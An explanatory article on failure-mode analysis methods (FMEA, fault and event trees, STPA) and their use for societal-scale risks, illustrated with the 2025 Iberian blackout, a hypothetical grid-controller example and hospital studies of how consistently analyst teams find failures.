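# Failure-mode analysis and countermeasure testing for technological risks to whole societies

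## Failure modes, countermeasures and risks to whole societies

Failure-mode analysis is a family of engineering methods for working out how a system could fail before it does. Analysts list the ways each part can fail, trace what each failure would cause, and rank the results so that designers know where to add protection and what to test. Engineers developed the methods for weapons, spacecraft and nuclear reactors. Analysts have since applied them to whole societies that depend on a technology such as nuclear power, high-containment biology (laboratory work on the most dangerous pathogens) or artificial intelligence (AI), and that could suffer badly if the technology failed.

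### The basic terms

A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a part, step or function can fail to do what it should. In a car, pressing the brake pedal moves fluid through pipes and hoses, which squeezes the brake pads against the discs. A hose can leak, burst or clog, and each of these is a separate failure mode. The term also covers human procedures. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of confirming a patient's drug allergies, where staff can record none of the allergies or only some of them.

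An *effect* is what a failure mode causes, first nearby and then for the whole system. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), for many years the most widely used manual, distinguishes three levels of effect. For the leaking hose, the local effect is low pressure in the hose, the effect one level up is that the wheel does not brake, and the end effect is that the car needs a longer distance to stop.

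Brake failure on an empty road may hurt nobody. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad but possible conditions. In this example, the hazard is a car that is moving in traffic and cannot stop in the space ahead of it. Thomas (2013) gives nearly this definition in teaching slides on STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a newer method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for practitioners. A leaking hose can cause this hazard, but so can a driver with perfect brakes who follows too closely, so a list of broken parts is never a full list of dangers.

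A *countermeasure* is anything people add to prevent, detect, contain or recover from a failure. Regular inspection prevents some leaks, and a dashboard light reveals others. Modern cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. A car with only one circuit would have what the Department of Defense calls a single failure point, an item whose failure makes the whole system fail because nothing backs it up.

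A *countermeasure test* is a trial, drill or simulation meant to show whether a countermeasure works when needed. For example, an engineer could drain one brake circuit, drive round a test track and measure the stopping distance. DeRosier and colleagues say hospital teams must also check that the fix has not created a new weakness elsewhere. The track test would not be enough to check this for the brakes, because it can't show whether an owner would see the warning light, notice that the car still stops, and keep driving for a month.

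### A failure the size of two countries

A *societal-scale risk* is a possible harm to a whole country or humanity, not only to a technology's users or neighbours. An electricity grid carries this kind of risk. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, summarised an inquiry by 49 experts in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which describes the outage as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

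The problem was excessive voltage. Grid operators hold voltage down partly by using generators and other equipment to absorb reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing any work. Generators also have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage passes a set limit. That day, the disconnections undermined the voltage control. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed others past their limits.

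The timings come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the findings. The first large loss, 355 megawatts around Granada, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that. These losses total about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost according to the trade publication Digital Substation. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

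In failure-mode terms, one failure mode was that many wind and solar plants, though not broken, did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. They ran at a fixed power factor, a constant ratio between useful and reactive power, so their voltage support depended on their output rather than on the voltage. The end effect was a blackout across the Iberian Peninsula. The hazard existed before anything disconnected, because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators began to disconnect.

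Spain's countermeasures included shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in service, partly because operators had needed to disconnect reactors when voltage was low during earlier grid oscillations. The Spanish and French operators successfully damped those oscillations by following their common protocol, but the measures they used also raised the voltage.

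Automatic load shedding, which cuts off blocks of customers to stop a grid's frequency from collapsing, then started in both countries. It might well have passed a test the day before, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop the blackout, because cutting demand does not lower a voltage that is too high.

### Three questions behind every method

All the methods try to answer the same three questions, which Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put in their standard form. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is then the whole set of these triplets:

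R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk with a whole curve, which gives for each level of damage the probability of suffering at least that much. They object to the common shorthand "risk is probability times consequence", which reduces the curve to a single average. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a million people once in a million years both average one death a year, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. For societal-scale risks, the high-damage end of the curve is the part that matters, and the average hides it.

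They use "hazard" more loosely than STPA analysts do, to mean any source of danger. The ocean, for example, is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to someone crossing it in a liner. They write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. The formula is figurative, but it shows that adding safeguards reduces the risk without ever bringing it to zero.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of the risks of nuclear power plants, had objected that any such list is finite while the number of possible scenarios is infinite, and that sceptics worry about the scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and give two replies. First, the alternatives to reactors also need a risk analysis, which would have the same gap, so the gap alone is not a reason to choose one over the other. Second, analysts can add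 a line to the table, scenario N + 1, for everything they have missed, and ask what probability to assign it given that nothing in it has happened yet.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. All the lists are incomplete, but the failure modes they omit may not be equally serious. What engineers have overlooked about a gas turbine is probably less serious than what biologists have overlooked about an engineered virus. The second reply does quantify the complaint, but little evidence supports that number while a technology is new.

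In practice, analysts still cannot prove that they have listed every important failure mode, a property they call *completeness*. Kaplan (1997) recalls adding a small "c" to the formula to stress that the set ought to be complete. Garrick wrote that if he could single out one criticism of quantitative risk analysis, it would be that the assessments are not complete.

### From munitions to hospitals

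The oldest of the methods is FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), a worksheet that works upward from each part's failure modes to their effects. It began with MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of 1949. That was nine years before the founding of the space agency NASA, which Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits with the invention. NASA did make the method famous, and its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave engineers on the Apollo moon program a way to find the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and danger to the crew. According to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration*, car makers followed in the 1970s, after Ford's trouble with the Pinto, a small car with a fire-prone fuel tank. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects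 analysis outputs*, date the first uses in health care to the early 1990s. The US veterans' hospitals introduced their own version in August 2001. According to ECRI's *Hospitals Tackle New JCAHO Requirement with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2002), accredited American hospitals then had until July 2002 to examine one high-risk process for possible failures, and many chose FMEA.

In the foreword to its 1980 manual on failure-mode analysis, the Department of Defense admitted that probably the greatest criticism of the method was "its limited use in improving designs". Analysts finished too late or worked apart from the designers. The manual did not apply to software. The Reliability Analysis Center warned that the numbers used to rank failures were subjective and showed only relative severity.

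Adapting the method from machines to even one hospital department was difficult. DeRosier and colleagues report that when staff at the veterans' hospitals applied the industrial severity scale to patient care, every process scored 10, the maximum, because almost any failure in care can injure a patient. Since the scale could not rank the processes, they wrote a new one. They also learned to keep the subject small. One hospital set out to analyse its whole process for dispensing medication, realised that this would be a monumental task, and limited the analysis to medicines taken by mouth.

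### What changes when the system is a society

An FMEA begins from drawings, a parts list or at least a diagram of functions, and a society has none of these because nobody designed it. Engineers did design the Iberian grid, piece by piece, but it still surprised its operators, and the 49 experts needed ten months to reconstruct a few minutes of its behaviour. Some technologies make this worse. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that AI developers lack a complete blueprint even of their own product, because training fits its internal structure to data and no engineer specifies it.

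An analyst who assumes that people will behave the same way after safeguards are added will tend to overrate the safeguards. Unlike a brake hose, a driver may respond to a second brake circuit. Someone who trusts the brakes more may drive faster or closer to the car in front, which cancels part of the added safety. People also adapt to rules and prices. Spain required its conventional power stations to follow a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but ENTSO-E found no economic consequence for failing to do so, and some stations diverged from the requirement. Deliberate attackers adapt the most, since they look for whatever the countermeasure does not cover.

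Analysts also have few past failures to count. Manufacturers know how often a relay sticks because they have watched great numbers of relays. The Iberian blackout had no precedent of its kind, and Touzet and colleagues note a complete lack of historical data for AI. Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency, which observers measure over repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief, and argue that analysts can properly use probability for events that happen once. This allows analysts to state a number but doesn't tell them whether it is accurate. A clean record is also limited evidence that catastrophes are rare. If they strike at random at a steady rate, thirty years without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every ten years.

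Some failures also cannot be repaired. According to Digital Substation, power returned to all of Portugal after 12 hours and to Spain after 16, and the experts could then study the blackout and recommend changes. After the release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person, nobody can return the system to its earlier state. Recovery measures are then much less useful, and so is learning from accidents, on which most of engineering safety has depended.

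Finally, no single body has authority over all the countermeasures. In the military manual, a contractor does the analysis and a customer can order a change. The hospital worksheet lists a person responsible for each action and has a box to record management's agreement. The recommendations after the blackout concern power stations, owners of small solar installations, local distributors, national grid operators and regulators, who have no common manager. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically deployable, so the hard part is getting many separate organisations to adopt them and keep them working together.

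### Two rival approaches

Supporters of the *precautionary approach* would not base a decision about a dangerous technology on failure analysis, because they doubt that analysts can foresee the failures that matter. They would restrict a technology that may do grave harm before anyone has proved the harm. They would rather give up some benefits than learn about those failures from an accident.

Supporters of the *incremental approach* would introduce the technology in small, reversible steps and correct it as errors appear. They too distrust long lists of imagined failures, but they expect experience to reveal the real failures while they are still small enough to survive.

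Failure analysis requires more foresight than either. Whether people can have that much foresight about a whole society is partly an empirical question. The evidence comes from experiments on analysts, past analyses of large technologies and of AI, interviews and company documents, the accident record, trials of countermeasures, and drills. The question for each source is what people can learn from it about using the methods at this scale.

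## How the methods work, and what follows from their logic

The main methods differ in where the analyst starts. An FMEA starts from the parts of a system, a fault tree from one unwanted event, an event tree from an initial disturbance, and STPA from the commands that keep the system under control. The differences are easiest to see when analysts apply all four methods to the same system.

Suppose a country has six regional electricity grids, joined by power lines. In each region, an automated controller keeps supply equal to demand. Every few seconds it reads the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and adjusts the output of batteries and power stations. One company supplies all six controllers and sends them the same software updates. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

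### FMEA, from the parts upward

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the risk analysis that the car industry uses most, according to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG 2019), an American association of carmakers and suppliers. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook with seven steps, which VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) summarises.

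For the grid, the team would first plan the work and set its boundary, such as one regional controller and everything that sends it data. Second, it would list the parts inside that boundary and how they connect. Third, it would write down what each part should do. For example, a battery's meter should report how much charge is left. Fourth, in the failure analysis itself, the team would work out how each function could fail, why, and with what effects. It would then rate the risk, choose countermeasures, and document the results. The team would assign each countermeasure a person and a deadline, and later confirm that it worked.

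The ratings usually run from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) is how often the failure happens. Detection (D) is how hard the failure is to notice in time, so a 10 means that almost nobody would notice. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, or RPN. Two rows of the grid's worksheet might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect nearby | Effect on the region | S | O | D | RPN | Countermeasure |
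|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery meter | Reports more charge than the battery holds | Controller orders power that the battery cannot deliver | Operator buys replacement power at a high price | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | Compare the meter with the energy that has flowed in and out |
| Update link | Installs an update with a wrong limit | Controller orders too little power when demand peaks | Blackout | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | Run each update on a simulator first |

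After choosing a countermeasure, the team rates the row again. If the simulator would reveal most faulty updates, the detection rating might improve from 8 to 3, and the RPN would fall from 192 to 72. But the simulator also adds its own failure modes, such as a technician testing one version of the update and installing another. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, when they used FMEA to compare ways of checking radiation plans for cancer patients. In their analysis, preparing the data for a check, through extra exports, format conversions and manual transfers, could raise the risk score before the check itself lowered it.

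### Why the risk priority number misleads

Both rows have an RPN of 192, so a team that ranks risks by RPN would treat them as equally urgent. If a meter error costs $10,000 and happens 50 times a year, it costs an average of $500,000 a year. If a faulty update causes a $1 billion blackout once every 20 years, it costs an average of $50 million a year, which is 100 times as much.

Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". His main objection is that the ratings are ordinal: they put effects in order without measuring the distance between them. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by anything has no defined meaning. Suppose the team relabels the ten levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The levels stay in the same order and the grid is unchanged, but the meter's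 RPN becomes 256 and the update's becomes 3,072.

Shebl and colleagues quantify Bowles's other objections. Only 120 of the 1,000 values between 1 and 1,000 can occur, because no product of three ratings can contain a prime factor above 10. The largest possible value is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a gap of 100 at the top of the scale may be a single step. Many values can also come from several combinations of ratings, and 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations with very different implications.

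The same small change in a score can also raise one RPN much more than another. If the grid team decides that both effects are slightly worse than it thought and adds one point of severity to each row, the meter's RPN rises to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the update's to only 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. The team would now fix the meter first, although it has also raised its severity score for the blackout. A team can easily be one point off, so the order of its list may depend on rounding.

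*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that the severity scale has a problem even before anyone multiplies its scores, because it ranks four different kinds of effect together: annoyance, loss of a secondary function, loss of a main function, and danger to people. The paper also questions whether a hazard is any less severe because somebody can detect it. That depends on when they detect it. An engineer who finds the wrong limit on a simulator has prevented the blackout, while an operator who notices the falling frequency may have a few seconds to respond. A single detection rating can easily hide this difference.

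Users of the RPN knew about some of these problems and had a partial remedy. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older car-industry rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. This protects against the worst mistakes, but it would not cover the blackout in the worksheet, which has a severity of 8.

The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with tables that assign an Action Priority of high, medium or low to each combination of the three ratings, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls when the priority is high, and should do so when it is medium. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another standard that carmakers use, has since introduced the same method.

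This removes the multiplication, and with it the false precision of a number like 192. The ratings are still matters of judgement, and with three ranks for 1,000 combinations, quite different failures must still share a rank. A bigger problem for whole societies is that the severity scale stops at 10 in both versions. If a failure that can kill one driver scores 10, a failure that can kill a million people can't score higher. An analyst of societal-scale risks would need a new scale, as the veterans' hospitals did when all their processes scored the maximum.

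Some experts who accept the criticism still use the RPN. Emert and colleagues list its weaknesses in an appendix but defend it for the narrower purpose of comparing several countermeasures against one baseline, with the same failure modes and scorers. They rated 44 failure modes first with no checks on the radiation plan and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the treatment machine's log files lowered the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and an independent recalculation of the dose by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues call the results "semi-quantitative, not probabilistic" and warn against using them to declare one kind of check the best.

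The defence works only when one countermeasure rates at least as well as another on every row and better on some, because it is then better whatever numbers stand for the levels. But here log files did best on failures in delivering the radiation, while measurements helped more broadly with planning and preparation. When each option rates better on some rows, the totals depend on the arithmetic that Bowles objected to, so the gap between 40.3% and 34.7% means little. The practical advice to combine the checks and use each where it is strongest doesn't depend on that gap.

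### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction to an FMEA. The analyst picks one unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after teaching the method to its staff for several years.

One example of a top event is a regional blackout. In this example, two faults can make the controller send a dangerous command: a frozen frequency sensor (F) or a faulty update (U). Three safeguards can still prevent a blackout. A limit check blocks commands outside a safe range, a backup controller takes over if the first one misbehaves, and relays cut off some customers before the whole grid collapses. Engineers call this layered protection *defence in depth*, because each layer is there in case the ones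 before it fail.

The analyst connects events with gates. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough, so F and U sit under an OR gate that leads to "dangerous command". Under an AND gate, all the events below must happen. The blackout needs the dangerous command and also the failure of the limit check (L), the backup controller (K) and the relays (R):

Blackout = (F or U) and L and K and R

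The analyst uses this to derive the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. This example has two, {F, L, K, R} and {U, L, K, R}. Each is minimal because no three of its failures would cause the blackout on their own. Both sets require four failures to occur together, so the system looks safe.

Suppose the supplier used the same timekeeping module (M) in all three safeguards, and they all stop working if it fails. The tree then has two new minimal cut sets, {F, M} and {U, M}, with two failures each. If the faulty update also breaks the module, U alone is a cut set, and the three safeguards have a single point of failure. Because the supplier sends the same update to all six regions, the whole country shares that point of failure. An analyst can find this without any probabilities, just by knowing that the safeguards share a module.

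An event tree works forward from a first event, here the dangerous command, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard succeeds or fails. A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two kinds of tree, with the causes of one central event on the left, its consequences on the right, and the safeguards marked along each path.

### What a shared weakness does to the numbers

Suppose each of the three safeguards fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one says nothing about the others, the probability that all three fail is

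0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as the timekeeping module. This is a common-cause failure, and its probability is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

The other failures are still independent and add less than one in a million, so the total probability is about 5 in 10,000. This is some 500 times higher than before, even though each safeguard on its own is as reliable as it was.

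With ten dangerous commands a year, the event tree gives these illustrative results:

| What happens after a dangerous command | Effect | If failures are independent | If 5% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit check works | None | 9.9 times a year | 9.9 times a year |
| Limit check fails, backup controller works | Brief disturbance | Once in 10 years | Once in 11 years |
| Both fail, relays work | Some districts lose power | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,100 years |
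| All three fail | Regional blackout | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 200 years |

The first three lines are almost the same in both columns, so an operator with decades of careful records could not tell from them which column described the grid. With shared failures, total blackouts would also be more than five times as common as the partial ones that people might expect as a warning. A common cause can produce a catastrophe without any near misses first, so people who hope to learn from near misses may have none to study.

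The same calculation can be used to compare countermeasures. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same module would change almost nothing, because the module would disable that one too, and the blackout would still occur once in 200 years. Replacing the relays with equally reliable ones from another company that share nothing with the other two safeguards would reduce the frequency to about once in 17,000 years. A society that depends on one supplier can therefore benefit far more from varying its safeguards than from adding another of the same kind.

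This estimate depends heavily on the 5%, however. At 1% the blackout would come about once in 1,000 years, and at 10% about once in 100. Failure records for single relays do not show how often three safeguards fail together. Engineers can learn that only from long experience with the combination, and otherwise they have to guess.

The lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787 show how both the estimate and the safeguards can go wrong. Leveson and Thomas recount that the manufacturer expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but that two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction that produced the smoke also cut the system's power, so the valves could not move. A fault tree that treated "battery produces smoke" and "smoke removal fails" as independent would have made the combination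 look unlikely.

### STPA, from the commands

An older method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), already covers more than broken parts. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design to find dangerous deviations from what the designers intended. STPA goes further by treating safety as a problem of control.

The first step is to name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the grid, the losses might be deaths and injuries, damaged equipment, and the loss of power supply. One hazard would be that supply and demand in a region differ by more than the reserves can correct. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and to name no parts in them, because a hazard such as "sensor failure" would direct attention to the sensor and away from other causes. Analysts then restate each hazard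 as a constraint for the designers. In this example, the constraint is that supply and demand must never differ by more than the reserves can correct.

In the second step, the analysts draw a map of who or what controls what. In the grid, the regulator sets rules for the national operator, the operator sets targets for the six regional controllers, and these send commands to batteries and power stations. Feedback goes the other way, as frequency readings, battery levels and reports. The supplier is on the map too, because its updates change how the controllers behave. An arrow shows only that one party can send commands to another, which may not obey them. The map alone can reveal a flaw, such as a controller that must make a decision without the feedback it needs. On the grid's map, no arrow joins the six regional controllers to one another.

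In the third step the analysts take each command in turn and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown here for the command to release power from the batteries:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the grid |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A power station stops and the controller orders nothing |
| The controller gives it when it should not | Other regions have already covered the shortfall |
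| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order comes after generators have begun to disconnect |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The batteries keep discharging after the station is back |

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. They are a real advantage over a blank sheet because they cover every way a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the situations that make it unsafe. For example, an analyst who isn't thinking about other regions will miss the case where those regions have already covered the shortfall.

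STPA is also a worst-case method by design. If the controller might give no order when a station stops, that failure stays on the list even though there is a backup controller, because the backup might fail too. An analyst using an event tree would multiply the probability of the same failure by the backup's one in 100 chance of failing, and might then drop it.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may break, its rules may be wrong, or another controller may send it a bad instruction. It may also have a wrong process model, which is the picture of the system it uses to choose commands. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. During a skid, the anti-skid function can briefly bring the wheel speed to zero. The sensor reads this speed correctly, but the brake software then registers the aircraft as stopped and does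 not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. The analysts must also look for safe commands that never take effect, for instance because a message to a battery gets lost.

This last step requires the most skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal approach because beginners may get stuck and analysts need a way to check for missing scenarios. So completeness, the weak point of the older methods, is a problem in STPA too.

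### A blackout in which nothing fails

Another feature of the imaginary grid shows what STPA can add. The supplier developed its controller in a trial in one region. The controller calculated from the frequency how much power was missing and ordered exactly that much from the batteries. The trial went well, and the country bought five more controllers.

A storm takes a 600-megawatt power station out of service. The six grids are connected, so the frequency falls in all of them, and all six controllers calculate that 600 megawatts are missing. Each orders 600 megawatts from its own batteries. Together they add 3,600 megawatts, 3,000 more than the country needs. The frequency rises, and every controller calculates a surplus of 3,000 megawatts and orders a cut of that size. If the equipment could carry out all six orders, this would remove 18,000 megawatts and leave a shortfall of 15,000. Before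 that happens, generators disconnect to protect themselves, as they should, and the whole country loses power.

The arithmetic is simple. If the imbalance is *e* and *n* controllers each correct all of it, the next imbalance is

*e* − *n* × *e* = (1 − *n*) × *e*

A single controller that corrects the whole imbalance brings it to zero, so the trial succeeded. If two controllers each correct the whole imbalance, it changes sign and keeps its size. With six, it changes sign and becomes five times as large at every step. Designers of real grids avoid this by having each region or power station correct only a share of the imbalance.

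The sensors were accurate, the batteries delivered what the controllers ordered, the software followed its specification, and the generators' protection worked. Losing the power station was a normal event that the controllers existed to handle. An FMEA of one controller has no row for what followed, because no part failed. Someone could add "controllers overcorrect together" to a fault tree, but only after thinking of it. STPA gives an analyst two prompts that point towards it, which are the second row of the table of unsafe commands and a map showing that no controller receives feedback about what the others have ordered.

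Real accidents have had the same form. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every parked car on a ferry does. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

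Leveson draws a general argument from such cases. Analysts who study parts one by one and then combine the results are assuming four things:

- the parts work independently of one another;
- each part behaves the same alone as it does within the whole;
- no feedback loops or other indirect influences connect the parts;
- the analyst can understand the interactions by looking at two parts at a time.

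Leveson accepts that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for the electromechanical systems of the past. Software has made systems so interconnected that the assumptions often fail, and the grid in the storm breaks all four. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) extends the criticism to all methods built on chains of failure events, which cannot easily represent complex human decisions, software errors or the way an organisation is run. Probabilities are particularly difficult because, while a relay wears out at some average rate, faulty software does the same wrong thing every time the same situation arises. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI systems.

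The examples prove that accidents can happen without a failed part, and these accidents are serious enough to justify a method for finding them. The examples don't show what share of accidents are of this kind, because Leveson and Thomas chose them to make the point. Leveson tells engineers that the new view extends the old one and does not invalidate it, so the argument doesn't make the older methods useless. Experiments are needed to show whether teams find more of the important failures with STPA.

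### What each method cannot show

In an FMEA, the analyst fills in each row as if everything else were working, which hides dangerous combinations of failures. For example, if the limit check fails while no dangerous command arrives, nothing happens, so the team may well give that failure a low severity. Yet the limit check appears in both of the original cut sets. The team could not solve this by adding rows for combinations, because a worksheet with 300 failure modes has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three.

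Defenders of FMEA reply that nobody should use it alone. Its rows supply the basic failures for a fault tree, which then shows how they combine. FMEA is also good at finding single failure points, and a team can give a shared element, such as the supplier's update, its own row and trace its effects in all six regions. An FMEA can also cover much more than hardware. In the hospitals, 33 of the 44 failure modes that Emert and colleagues rated involved people, procedures, communication or the way staff use the equipment. These are good replies, but the team must know which elements are shared before it can give them rows. Sharing is obvious when six controllers come from one supplier, but less so when six suppliers have all bought the same timekeeping module.

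Fault trees depend on a known top event. An analyst who draws a tree for "blackout" will learn nothing about a controller that keeps the lights on by slowly wearing out the country's batteries. Event trees have a similar limitation because they need a known first event. Both methods also need probabilities to give a frequency, and for a new technology those probabilities may be little better than guesses.

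The defenders' best answer is that much of a tree's value doesn't depend on probabilities. The minimal cut sets exposed the timekeeping module without any. When a number is uncertain, analysts can try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. Buying relays from another company is a good idea at all three values used above (1%, 5% and 10%). Touzet and colleagues add that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs, and they recommend structured, calibrated expert judgement with the uncertainty stated openly.

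Official reviewers have taken a similar view. The NRC published its handbook on the recommendation of a review group, which held that the agency could and should use fault and event trees more widely. NASA reached the same conclusion later. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low probability of success, which discouraged NASA from making more such calculations. It still had to decide whether to launch, and it relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. It took up fault trees and PRA in earnest only after that loss.

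STPA produces a list of unsafe commands and scenarios but does not rank them or indicate which are likely. The designers of a single aircraft may be able to deal with them all. A government with a fixed budget and several thousand scenarios for its electricity supply has to choose which to address first.

Leveson and Thomas answer that every result traces back to one or more losses, so people can rank the losses and then order the results accordingly. This helps when the losses differ a lot, for example when some scenarios end in deaths and others in late trains. In the grid, nearly every unsafe command leads to the same blackout, so almost all the results would tie for first place. The 2023 guide to STPA from the Finnish research organisation VTT instead includes a risk priority number for picking out the most critical results. This produces an order, but if analysts calculate the number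 by multiplying ordinal ratings, all of Bowles's objections apply.

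## Experiments on analysts: do different teams find the same failures?

If a method is reliable, two competent teams that apply it to the same system should produce similar lists of failures. If it is valid, the lists should also include the failures that actually happen. Researchers have tested reliability and validity mostly in hospitals, where the processes are short, the staff know them well, and somebody records what goes wrong.

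### One drug process, two lists

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two large English teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. The teams separately used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into the same main steps, and a researcher who shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks mapped it in much the same way. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' scores also differed so much that they would have spent money on different problems.

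Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch carries a mark. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for lists. Team B found 17 of Team A's 50 failures, or 34%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 failures are also 34% of the total, and the total is

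N = 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 failures, so about 64 would be missing from both lists. This is an illustration, not a result of the study.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. This is probably false. Some failures are obvious to anyone who works on a ward, so both teams find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Suppose the process has 21 obvious failures, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 329 obscure ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team would then list about 50 failures, and about 17 would be on both lists, as happened here. The true total would be 350, but the calculation would still give about 147.

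The difference matters when deciding how many teams to hire. Six such teams would together find about 92% of the failures if their lists were independent, but about half in the example with 350 failures.

### What the teams missed

Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body and seven were omitted doses, the failure that staff in the teams' own hospitals reported most often. A consultant who reviewed the lists noticed that they also left out allergy checks.

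The teams' scores also differed from the reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the teams than the omitted doses are, because staff do not report everything. Complete reporting would still have included the omitted doses, and might have revealed more gaps in the teams' analyses.

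Gilmore and Rowbottom made a similar check at a British cancer centre in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021). Their team's list of failure modes for lung radiotherapy did not cover 13 of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times, which a team worried about radiation errors might not think of as failures. The rest included two missed scans and a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

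A more controlled experiment took place at a London clinic for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues formed two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. One team used the hospital version of FMEA. The other used SWIFT (structured what-if technique), a form of brainstorming with prompts such as "what if the patient list was not obtained?" Both teams had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work.

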